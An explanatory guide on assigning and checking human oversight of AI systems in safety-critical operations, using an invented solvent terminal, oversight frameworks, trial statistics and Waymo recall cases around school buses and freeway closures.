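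The driver was distracted and had been trained to take over in an emergency, so she was partly responsible. But each of Uber's omissions left more problems for her to notice and correct. A prompt warning would have given her more time, and better monitoring might have helped Uber notice that its drivers were trusting the system too much.

Lawton and colleagues, writing about doctors, call a person in this position a "liability sink", because they absorb the blame for an AI system's outputs without having created them, and perhaps without understanding them well enough to prevent the harm. M. C. Elish had earlier used the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers, because blaming the operator protects the organisation.

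Because the Tempe analysis had the benefit of hindsight, Ryan and colleagues also applied the method to a system still in development, their own AI tool for people with type 2 diabetes. The tool predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, over the next six months. A doctor uses it as a second opinion.

The white paper reports that the training data had about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived patients. About 15% of values were missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5% for the others, so the tool may work less well for poorer patients. The diagram helped to show why nobody had prevented this. Clinic staff kept the records to treat people, and nobody had ever had the job of gathering data for an AI system. The team added the task of compensating for the bias and gave it to the developer,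 who has the skills to do it.

Ryan and colleagues also recognised problems with the safeguards they proposed. For a wrong or conflicting prediction, these included studying the tool's explanation, talking to the patient and relying on clinical expertise. Doing so could overload the doctor and lengthen consultations, and a tool meant to help might increase the doctor's burden of risk.

There is little evidence for the method so far. Its developers have had encouraging comments from experts, but they have not yet run a formal study with safety engineers in industry or tried it on a real safety case. They also lack firm criteria for deciding when someone who contributed to an accident should be held accountable. The diagrams help a company raise questions, but it still needs other evidence that its answers are right.

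### Oversight away from the control room

The person at the screen cannot do all the oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task that the AI helps with from the work of overseeing it, and divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, people deal with single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns over weeks or months and change the system or how people use it. In compliance oversight, they enforce laws and contracts. In every layer somebody monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. The layers describe roles, so one person may work in two of them.

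Their air-traffic-control example shows why the layers depend on each other. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, calculate flight paths, warn of conflicts and recommend ways to avoid them. A controller compares these outputs with radar and other information, and can accept, modify or override a recommendation, check with a pilot or supervisor, or switch the function off and return to manual procedures. A supervisor watches several sectors at once and can split a busy one between controllers.

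A controller who rejects a bad route protects the aircraft involved, but may not know that colleagues in other sectors have rejected similar routes all week. Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers look for such systemic errors by reviewing the logs of rejected recommendations and replaying incidents, and they retrain the model if necessary. Compliance staff can demand evidence and suspend a system. If controllers can only override recommendations, they can reject the same error every day without anyone correcting it.

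Filling in the template also revealed weak points. In air traffic control, oversight might fail because the division between controller and supervisor is unclear or the controller has too much to do. In the example of an AI system that assesses job applicants, two people had formal oversight duties, and each might have left the problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues applied the template to four fields to see whether it was workable, but did not measure whether it prevents harm. Air traffic control is also an easy case in some respects, because its staff are highly trained, regulation is strict and backup systems can get every aircraft down safely.

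At the terminal, the operations manager would probably be responsible for systemic oversight and could review a month of alarms with the technician and the supplier. This oversight needs its own row in the table, because otherwise it will happen only after an accident.

### Can the person do it?

A person named in the table can have a duty but lack the means to carry it out, the same "capability gap" as a ship's master. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if four conditions hold. A company can check each allocation against these conditions.

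The person needs causal power, which means being able to take an action that changes the outcome. For a factory robot, this could be pressing a stop button. For software that assesses university applicants, it may be enough to disregard the output and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or taking an action that others in the workplace ignore. The valve button at the terminal would be close to a pseudo-option if the operator had to phone the manager for permission to press it.

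The person also needs what they call epistemic access: enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it. This knowledge need not be perfect. At the terminal, the operator has to know both that the model is unreliable in fog and that there is fog.

Self-control is the ability to choose the right action and carry it through. A drunk or exhausted operator lacks it, and a healthy operator may lack it too if the job is too dull. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. The remedy in that case is to change the job, because telling the person to concentrate will not work for long.

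The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. Most operators do, but employers can weaken that intention. If the terminal paid a bonus for unloading ships quickly, the operator would have a reason to hope that each alarm was false.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) are together sufficient for moral responsibility. The same conditions can therefore be used to judge whether an allocation is fair, because a company has a weak case for blaming an operator who lacked any of them. *Don't blame me* (2026) similarly found that participants who oversaw a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less of a cause of the crash, if they had been given no meaningful choice. The study measured feelings, so it does not show that a meaningful choice would have made participants better at the task.

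The four conditions have no thresholds, so a company has to decide how much knowledge or power is enough. Time is also only implicit in them, although an operator who knows what to do but learns of a problem too late has no causal power in practice. Time is worth checking separately because it is easy to overlook and fairly easy to measure.

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. One of the participants' main requests was for a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks.

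At the terminal, suppose that solvent from a leaking pipeline would reach the river in six minutes. The system needs up to 30 seconds to raise an alarm. The operator may need a minute to finish a radio call and turn to the screen, and another minute to judge the picture. The valve takes 45 seconds to close. The total is 3 minutes 15 seconds, so the allocation passes with 2 minutes 45 seconds to spare. These figures are invented. A real company should time the steps in unannounced drills, including at night, because people tend to overestimate their own speed.

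### The terminal's table, with a mistake in it

The company at the invented terminal might produce the following table, which covers five tasks. The fog task appears twice because the first version was wrong.

| Task | Senses | Decides | Acts | Can override | Answers for the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal: raise an alarm for a leak | Cameras | Model | Alarm | Operator, who can dismiss the alarm or close the valve without one | Operations manager |
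| Emergency: stop the flow after an alarm | Operator, from the camera picture | Operator | Operator, with the valve button | Ship's officer, who can stop the ship's pumps | Operator |
| Degraded, first version: find leaks in fog during unloading | Operator, from the camera pictures | Operator | Operator, with the valve button | Nobody | Operator |
| Degraded, corrected | Second worker on the pipeline, with a gas detector | Second worker | Operator, on a radio call | Ship's officer, who can stop the ship's pumps | Operations manager |
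| Maintenance: return a camera to use after cleaning | Technician, with a test picture | Technician | Technician | Operator, who can refuse to accept it | Technician |
| After an update: decide whether to rely on the new model | Technician, with recorded test videos | Operations manager | Technician, who installs it or restores the old one | Operator, who can ask for a patrol instead | Operations manager |

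In the first row the operations manager answers for the result because the manager chose to rely on the model.

The first version of the fog row hands over to the operator, probably because the model is weak in fog. The operator can close the valve and presumably wants to prevent a spill, but fog also whitens the pictures on the operator's screen, so the operator has no better information than the model. Nobody could watch white screens for a whole shift while also logging deliveries and answering the radio. In Ryan and colleagues' terms, the task is misassigned and the operator is overloaded. Under the table, the operator would still be the person to blame if a leak reached the river.

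The company first proposes a patrol every half hour. This gives somebody better information but fails the time check, because a leak that starts just after the patrol has passed could run for almost 30 minutes. The manager rules that ships may unload in fog only if a second worker continuously walks the exposed stretch of pipeline, passing every point at least once every two minutes. With 30 seconds for the radio call and 45 seconds for the valve, the flow would stop within just over three minutes of a leak starting.

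The manager is accountable for this row because only the manager can pay for a second worker or make a ship wait. Besides adding wages, the change puts a person close to a possible leak of flammable liquid. The company may decide that it is better not to unload in fog at all.

### The case for one accountable person

Some people would object that all this is too complicated, and that one person should answer for everything, as a ship's master does. That would make investigations simpler, and someone who knows that the whole responsibility is theirs may be more careful than six people who each hold part of it.

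This objection reflects a real problem, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson described in 1980 as the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible. Some people then escape blame and others take too much. The hiring example shows how this can happen with only two overseers, and a long allocation table could make it easier for everyone to blame somebody else.

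But a table with one answerable post in each row keeps most of the clarity of having a single accountable person. The responsible person whom the IET describes could also answer for the whole table, making sure that every task has an owner and that every owner passes the test. The objection fails when the single accountable person is the one nearest the controls. Unlike a ship's master, who has wide authority over the ship, the terminal's night operator cannot hire a second worker, retrain the model or turn a customer away, and so cannot reasonably answer for a failure to do any of these.

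Concentrating accountability higher up can also give one person conflicting responsibilities. The terminal's operations manager, for example, has to keep ships moving and also decides when fog makes unloading too dangerous. Thompson recommends giving such responsibilities to different people and adding independent oversight. A safety adviser who does not report to the manager and can veto unloading would reduce the conflict.

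Munch and colleagues, by contrast, see some value in responsibility gaps, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an AI system does. They argue that such gaps spare individuals from unfair blame, and that leaving a decision to a machine can be a relief. Ryan and colleagues do not accept this as a reason to leave the gaps in place. They say that clarifying who is responsible protects people from unfair blame and lets an organisation learn from its mistakes. Their argument seems stronger for safety work, because the Tempe driver gained nothing from the uncertainty about Uber's part.

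### Reopening the table

An allocation that passed the test may later fail it, and a model update is the clearest reason to check again. Adelard explains that new training data can change a model's behaviour in unpredictable ways that may seem unrelated to that data. A supplier might improve detection at night and unknowingly make the system perform worse in rain. In air traffic control, changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they go into operation.

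Sensors also degrade and the plant may start to operate differently, so even an unchanged model may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. Operators' duties change too. An operator who is also given the job of booking lorries may take three minutes to turn to the screen instead of the one allowed. The company should also review the table when a key person leaves, when someone moves a camera or changes the alarm threshold, and after a failed drill, an accident or a near miss. Reviewing it on a fixed date as well will catch slow changes that nobody reports.

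After an accident, a review can avoid stopping at "operator error" by comparing the planned row with what happened, starting from the first cell. Stopping there is tempting because the operator usually acted last, and more training or a new operator costs little. At each cell, the reviewers use the guidewords to ask whether the information was late, the task was misassigned or the person was overloaded. They then ask whether the operator had the power, knowledge, self-control and time to act at that moment. If not, they look for the person who could have supplied what was missing and ask the same questions about that person.

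The tone of the questions also matters. In their white paper, Ryan and colleagues define moral responsibility as answerability, meaning that a person is responsible for an action if others can reasonably ask for their reasons. Whether the person is to blame depends on those reasons. This view fits what safety specialists call a just culture, in which people report mistakes and concerns because they do not expect automatic punishment.

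Suppose a leak at the terminal runs for twelve minutes on a foggy night, and the first draft of the report concludes that the operator failed to notice it. The reviewers investigate further and learn that the second worker was off sick, the roster had no replacement, and the manager had approved the roster. The operator also knew that nobody was on the pipeline, but let the unloading go ahead because the last person to delay a ship had been reprimanded. The operator still has to explain that choice, but the manager has to explain the roster and the reprimand.

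## Confirming the system is used only where it is known to work

At the invented terminal, the operations manager is responsible for the decision to rely on the cameras. To decide well, the manager has to know the system's operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions (place, weather, inputs, tasks and users) in which it has been shown to work. For road vehicles, this is called the operational design domain. The manager then has to keep the terminal's use of the cameras within that domain as the weather, the site and the software change.

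The procedure has seven steps:

1. Ask the supplier for the conditions in which it validated the system.
2. Restate them as conditions that someone on site can observe.
3. Compare them with the site.
4. Test the system in every condition that the supplier did not cover, or exclude that condition.
5. Enforce the limits.
6. Check again after any change to the model, the sensors or the surroundings.
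7. Decide in advance what will stop use.

### What to ask the supplier

Suppose the supplier advertises that the system finds 96% of leaks. That figure depends on the mix of test videos. If nine-tenths of them were filmed in daylight, and the system found 99% of the leaks by day but only 70% at night, it would find 96% overall. At a terminal where half the unloading takes place at night, the same system would find less than 85%. Adelard therefore wants the definition of an operating environment to cover how often each kind of input occurs, as well as the limits on what can occur.

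The manager should ask for the number of trials and misses in each condition, and should check which measure the supplier is quoting. Recall is the share of real leaks that the model detects, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. A model that raises an alarm only for the most obvious leaks can have high precision and still miss most leaks.

The origin of the test videos matters too. Developers often split one collection of data, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Adelard explains that this shows the model fits the data but cannot reveal a weakness that both parts share. If every video came from a dry site, the model could pass the test and still fail in rain. The manager also needs to know which cameras, liquids, alarm threshold and model version the supplier used, because a result for one threshold is weak evidence about another.

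If the supplier cannot answer, the manager should treat the condition as untested. The IET considers it critical that users know where a system works and where its behaviour may be unknown. If the supplier's instructions exclude a condition, the manager should exclude it too, as EU law will require for high-risk systems.

### The safe region, the effective region and the operational envelope

Adelard divides the conditions around an AI system into three overlapping regions. The operational envelope covers the conditions in which the company normally expects to use the system. The effective region is where the supplier's specifications and tests show that it performs well. The safe region is where the system remains safe, which engineers work out from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis. The operational envelope should lie entirely inside both other regions.

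The terminal can be inside the effective region but outside the safe one, or the reverse. On a clear day with the shutdown valve out of service for repair, the model would detect a leak but nobody could stop the flow quickly, so the terminal is outside the safe region. A manager who looked only at detection rates would overlook this. On a foggy night with no ship at the jetty and the pipeline empty, the cameras show very little and the model is ineffective, but the terminal is safe as far as the pipeline is concerned because there is nothing in it to leak. Fog during unloading puts the terminal outside both regions.

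Adelard notes that a system may leave its envelope and recover without help, provided it stays inside the safety and effectiveness regions. Monitors should intervene when it leaves either of those regions, so it makes sense to leave a margin. For example, the terminal could send the second worker to the pipeline when the fog starts to thicken, before the camera pictures turn white.

The effective region is the hardest to define. Adelard warns that even inside it, a learned model can fail on inputs far from those that engineers would expect to cause trouble. The company may also be unable to tell whether the region covers the whole envelope. The terminal cannot tell after its summer trial, because it wants to unload ships day and night all year but its evidence comes mostly from dry days.

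### Conditions that people on site can observe

An instruction to use the system "in good visibility" does not help an operator decide whether tonight's mist is too thick. The technician could fix a numbered board at the far end of the pipeline, and visibility would count as good if the operator could read the number on the camera picture. The instruction can specify a light sensor reading instead of "daylight". The technician could also draw the outline of a tank on the screen. If the camera moved, the operator would see at once that the tank no longer fitted the outline.

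With this list, the manager and the technician walk the site and note every difference from the supplier's conditions. They should visit at several times of day and ask the night shift what they have missed. In June they might not think of the low sun that reflects off the river in November, or of the steam that a neighbouring plant releases in cold weather. For each difference, the company has to test the system under that condition or exclude the condition from its use.

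### How many trials are enough

The company can test the cameras by staging small leaks with a hose and a harmless liquid. The liquid must look like the solvent on video, and the technician should record why the company thinks it does. If the model detects water more easily than the solvent, the trials are poor evidence that it will detect a solvent leak.

Suppose the system detects every staged leak. It may still miss some real ones, and a short calculation gives a limit on how many. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n detections in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

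p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

To support a claim that the miss rate is at most 5%, the company needs 59 trials with no misses. If the true rate were higher than 5%, that result would have less than a 5% chance of happening. A limit of 10% takes 29 trials with no misses, and a limit of 1% takes 299.

In the summer trial, the company staged 600 leaks by day and 10 at night, and the system detected them all. The upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.5% by day and 26% at night. The system may well be better than that at night, but one that missed a quarter of all leaks would still have had about a 6% chance of detecting all ten. The manager cannot rely on it at night, so excludes night use. If the company had pooled all 610 trials, it would have calculated a limit of 0.5% and applied it to the night as well.

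The company chose the 5% target itself. A SIL 1 safety function may fail in up to 10% of demands, and the operator and the valve will account for some of those failures. Trials without failures are not enough to claim a SIL, which also depends on how the system was developed.

The calculation also depends on how the company runs the trials. Ten leaks from the same hose in the same corner on one evening are closer to one trial than to ten. The company has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because if it keeps testing until the result looks good, it will pass too easily. If its plan allows for one miss, it needs 93 trials to support the same 5% limit. The company must also count false alarms during ordinary running, because a system that raised an alarm every minute would never miss a leak.

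Conditions multiply quickly. Day and night, combined with dry weather, rain and fog, make six conditions and 354 trials. Two types of camera would double that. The manager can save work by excluding conditions in which ships seldom unload. After the summer, the manager's list might look like this:

| Condition | What someone on site observes | Evidence | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry daylight | Light sensor above its set value, no rain | 600 staged leaks, no misses | Rely on the cameras |
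| Night | Light sensor below its set value | 10 staged leaks, no misses | Exclude; second worker walks the pipeline |
| Fog | Operator cannot read the numbered board on the screen | None | Exclude; second worker, or no unloading |
| Rain | Rain gauge | None | Exclude until 59 clean trials |
| Low winter sun | Glare on the river in the camera picture | None | Exclude; test in November |
| Camera in its installed position | Tank fits the outline on the screen | Technician's test picture | Do not rely on a camera that has moved |

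The list will disappoint whoever bought the system to find small leaks at night. But that decision would change if the system detected 49 more staged leaks on dry nights without missing any.

### Enforcing the limits

Operators forget written limits, especially when a ship is waiting. Adelard suggests choosing a narrower operating domain if it is easier to monitor, or changing the surroundings so the inputs stay within the domain. For example, the terminal could install floodlights and a sensor that warns when one fails. It would then need to test the cameras under the new lights.

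Some limits can be physical or automatic. Geofencing uses satellite positioning to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area. An interlock blocks an action until a condition holds. At the terminal, an interlock could prevent unloading from starting in the dark or in fog until the second worker has checked in from the pipeline. It should not close the valve by itself if fog arrives during unloading, because that would put a sudden load on the pipeline. It could instead sound an alarm, and the operator could ask the ship to slow its pumps and stop.

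Operators need to check the remaining limits at the start of each shift. The IET recommends standard operating procedures that set out what users should do, how and when. The terminal's operator could read the numbered board, compare each tank with its outline, and confirm that the model version on the screen matches the one on the manager's list. This might take three minutes. An operator who finds a difference should be able to stop relying on the cameras without asking permission.

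The cameras can keep running in an excluded condition, such as at night, while the technician collects more trials. An alarm would still be worth investigating. To guard against automation bias, the screen should then show clearly that the company is not relying on the cameras.

### Why the model should not judge its own limits

Researchers are developing out-of-distribution detectors, which estimate whether an input resembles the training data and could warn when conditions become unfamiliar. Adelard advises against relying heavily on them. All the methods assume that the training data match what the system will encounter in operation, and a detector that learns from unrepresentative data has the same gaps as the model. For instance, if the terminal's training videos included harmless mist, a detector might classify a foggy image as familiar even though none of those videos showed a leak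 in fog. Some methods may also make the model's predictions less accurate.

A separate light sensor or visibility meter avoids much of this problem because it measures one quantity and engineers can test it by ordinary means. Adelard points out that deciding whether an image meets a lighting condition is much harder than comparing a number with a limit.

Many models also produce a confidence value, such as the terminal's "leak" score. Adelard advises against reading such a value as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. The model may have learned to produce the score in the same way as its other outputs, so whatever makes it misread a picture can also produce a high score for the mistake. Other scores measure how stable the output is when the input changes slightly, but a model can be consistently wrong.

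Developers can improve the scores by calibration, adjusting them until about 90% of the test videos that score 0.9 show a leak. This is useful, but it holds only for videos like those in the test, with a similar proportion of leaks. Adelard suggests that the training data for a leak detector might deliberately contain more leaks than occur in real life. Suppose half the videos used for calibration show a leak. Among these videos, one that scores 0.9 is nine times as likely to show a leak as normal running. If only one video in 10,000 at the terminal shows a leak, a score of 0.9 there corresponds to a probability of about one in 1,100. The alarm is still worth checking, but an operator who expected nine alarms in ten to be real would soon stop trusting the system.

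Evidence from driverless taxis in 2026 mostly supports Adelard's caution, although it concerns whole vehicles and does not test a particular type of detector. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered freeway construction zones, in some cases because they failed to recognise the zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down, but did not always stop. A listing of that recall, *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), describes the interim remedy as a change to the scope of operations, which means Waymo limited where or when the cars drove while it worked on the software. Recall reports describe failures, so they do not show how often a car correctly recognised a danger and stopped.

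Adelard also describes monitors that keep a system's outputs within set bounds, such as a limit on how far a valve may open. These monitors would help little at the terminal, where the main danger is that the model gives no alert.

### Checking again after a change

Test results apply only to the version tested. Adelard expects that any change to a model's training data, algorithm or training process will probably require complete revalidation, because even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. IET asks for an impact assessment after any alteration that affects safety, followed by new testing and validation. It also mentions the simpler mistake of installing a configuration intended for a different machine.

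At the terminal, a new model version is fairly easy to check, because the technician can replay the recorded trials. The company should not share those recordings with the supplier, who might otherwise tune the model to pass them. A new camera takes more work to check, because the recordings came from the old one and the company has to stage the leaks again. It also has to do this after installing new floodlights or a tank that blocks part of the view. Slow changes, such as a lens clouding over, have no obvious date to prompt a check, but the company can look for them by staging one leak a month.

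A change in one part of a system can also expose a fault in another. Waymo's driverless taxis have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software wrongly classed some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first event it later traced to the fault happened on 22 September.

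### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading, and to stay stopped while its signals are on. Cameras on Austin's school buses record drivers who do not. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the Austin school district (Austin ISD) sent to Waymo, dated 20 November, reports 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Hafezizadeh of the school district said in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, stopping and then driving on. Some passed without stopping first.

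Five of the 19 passes came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. These passes show that the company gave its assurance too early. They do not prove that the update had failed, because Waymo was still installing it car by car until 17 November.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Such a limit is a normal part of an operating domain. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, included time-of-day restrictions in its definition of operating domain in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which it sent to Waymo during its investigation. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had stopped operating during those hours or planned to.

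Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating", the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The city could not overrule the company because Texas had barred cities in 2017 from regulating autonomous vehicles (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The district could issue tickets, which Waymo paid on time.

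On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software by then, so the recall took none off the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes a case on 12 January 2026. Shortly before 8 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, in which a distant person gives information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then drove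 past the bus, and nobody was hurt.

In this case the car correctly stopped and requested help, but one wrong word from an agent was enough to make it leave a safe state. A company that uses a person as the fallback needs to test that part of the system too, for example by sending agents recorded scenes with known answers. It could also require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, since waiting another 20 seconds would do little harm.

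According to Education Week (2026), the district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, and the district again asked for a pause at school times. By March it had issued 25 tickets. The NTSB has published only a preliminary account, dated 3 March, and has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

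In November 2026, NHTSA began examining the recall itself, opening a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

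The August release also may not explain every incident. Atlanta's schools counted nine passes by Waymo cars since May 2025, so at least one may have happened before that release. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it thought earlier incidents of this kind were likely.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo has a serious argument for continuing to operate. If a pause had put its passengers into ordinary cars for eight hours a day, it might have caused more injuries than it prevented. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers would. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's calculation that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more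 than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Human drivers also pass school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo car.

Waymo also said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman disagrees, and roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Neither claim can be confirmed without a count of how often the cars met a stopped bus, which NHTSA has asked Waymo to supply.

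The overall safety record also cannot show whether a system works in a particular condition. Safe miles on ordinary streets provide little evidence about how a vehicle behaves around school buses, just as 600 daytime trials at the terminal provide little evidence about how the system there performs at night. Koopman adds that if the fault was new, different software drove many of those miles.

Koopman points out that instead of pausing completely, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from buses. Either measure would have removed much of the risk at a lower cost than stopping for eight hours a day. Without these measures, Waymo's refusal to pause left children exposed to a known fault while the company tried out its repairs.

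Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the car. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

### Closed freeways

In April 2026 Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had countermeasures in place. On 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

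The company could therefore remove a condition from its operating domain within a day, after fewer events than the Austin district had recorded. A crash at freeway speed is likely to be severe, which may explain the difference. Rerouting a taxi is also easier than giving up morning and afternoon business.

The problem continued after the repair. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Fortune reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

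### Writing the stop rules in advance

Koopman asks what criteria should make a company stop operating its cars when it has proof that they are breaking the law, and whether outsiders should help decide. He suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force the company to pause operation or stop using the cars in a particular condition. Such a rule is easier to agree on before anyone knows what it will disrupt, because reasons to wait look weaker once, for example, a ship is already at the jetty.

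The terminal's manager could write that the company will stop relying on the cameras if:

- they miss a real leak of any size, or one of the monthly staged leaks;
- the model version changes and nobody has repeated the trials;
- a camera moves, or its picture freezes or blurs;
- false alarms exceed a set number in a week;
- the supplier reports a fault at another site that could also occur here.

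Some of these rules will stop a system that is working as well as the company expected. If the true miss rate is 5%, twelve monthly tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one miss. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 6%. The company can accept a few unnecessary stops because each one costs some extra wages, whereas an unnoticed leak could start a fire.

Before restarting the system after a fault, the terminal should require 59 new clean trials in the condition where the fault appeared, rather than accept the supplier's word that it is fixed. In Austin, Waymo declared the problem solved, but the school district kept finding new cases. Someone other than the operations manager, such as the independent safety adviser, should agree that the trials are convincing. The operator should be able to stop relying on the cameras immediately, without anyone else's agreement. For that to work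 on a Sunday afternoon, the company needs a second worker on call to walk the pipeline and a rule that unloading stops until that person arrives.

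## Deciding which anomalies operators must recognise

A stop rule works only if somebody notices that its condition has been met. At the invented terminal, the rule about frozen pictures is useless to an operator who cannot tell a frozen picture of a quiet pipeline from a live one. The company has to decide which anomalies to expect the operator to recognise, and find another defence against the rest.

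The list of anomalies that operators must recognise has to be short. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

### Causes, pathologies and symptoms

Adelard uses terms from medicine because it is hard to call an output an error when nobody has specified the right one. A pathology is an unwanted behaviour of the AI, such as inventing a fact. Its cause is a gap in development or assurance, which may lie in the data, the algorithm or the surrounding software. A symptom is something a person can observe in the output or on the screen.

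At the terminal, the cause might be training videos from dry sites, and the pathology might be a tendency to classify solvent vapour as mist. This pathology may have no symptoms. Adelard warns that some pathologies have none, especially when the output is wrong but highly plausible.

Pathologies also differ between types of AI. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, can repeat the same mistake because it learned to use the wrong features, but it does not invent facts. A list copied from another system may therefore be of little use. Adelard recommends research to build a broad catalogue of pathologies, but until one exists, each company has to do much of the work of identifying them itself.

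The work starts with the hazard analysis. Engineers draw the system boundary widely enough to include people and procedures, then describe the system from several viewpoints, such as its data flows, the operator's tasks and the supply chain. They apply guidewords to each part. For the video feed at the terminal, "less" could mean missing frames and "other" could mean pictures from the wrong camera. The engineers record what the operator would see for each deviation. They also decide when to repeat the analysis.

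The list of anomalies could easily reach forty entries, too many for anyone to remember. The company can merge entries that share a cue and a response. For example, a cobweb, condensation and a bent bracket all spoil the picture, and in each case the operator should stop relying on that camera and call the technician. These can be a single entry for the operator, although the technician still needs to know the separate causes.

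### From suspicion to correction

Adelard divides the handling of an error into eight activities. The examples are invented.

| Activity | At the terminal |
| --- | --- |
| Problem detection: a concern that something may be wrong | The operator notices that one camera has raised no alarms all week, although steam usually sets it off |
| Problem indication: telling someone who can investigate | The operator calls the technician |
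| Error detection: realising that there is an error, perhaps without knowing why | The technician stages a leak and the system misses it |
| Error indication: reporting the error to someone who can act | The technician tells the operations manager |
| Error investigation: looking into it | The technician compares old and new recordings |
| Error explanation: locating the error and its causes | A new floodlight has washed out part of the picture |
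| Error control: stopping the error from causing more harm | The manager excludes the camera and sends the second worker |
| Error correction: changing the system so that the error does not recur | The technician moves the light and repeats the trials |

Operators should act on a suspected anomaly before its cause is known. The operator in this example should stop relying on the camera as soon as they suspect a problem, even though finding the cause may take days. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system whenever they feel it is necessary, even if the investigation then finds no fault.

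### The sorting rule

Operators should be responsible for recognising an anomaly only if it has a visible cue, leaves enough time to act, and has a response within their authority. HSE similarly expects every alarm to have a defined response, and operators to have time to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse.

The cue needs the most thought. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer has to detect a cue and interpret it correctly. Interpretation depends partly on the consequences the overseer expects from a mistake. An operator who was once reprimanded for delaying a ship may want more evidence before deciding that a faint smudge on the screen is a leak.

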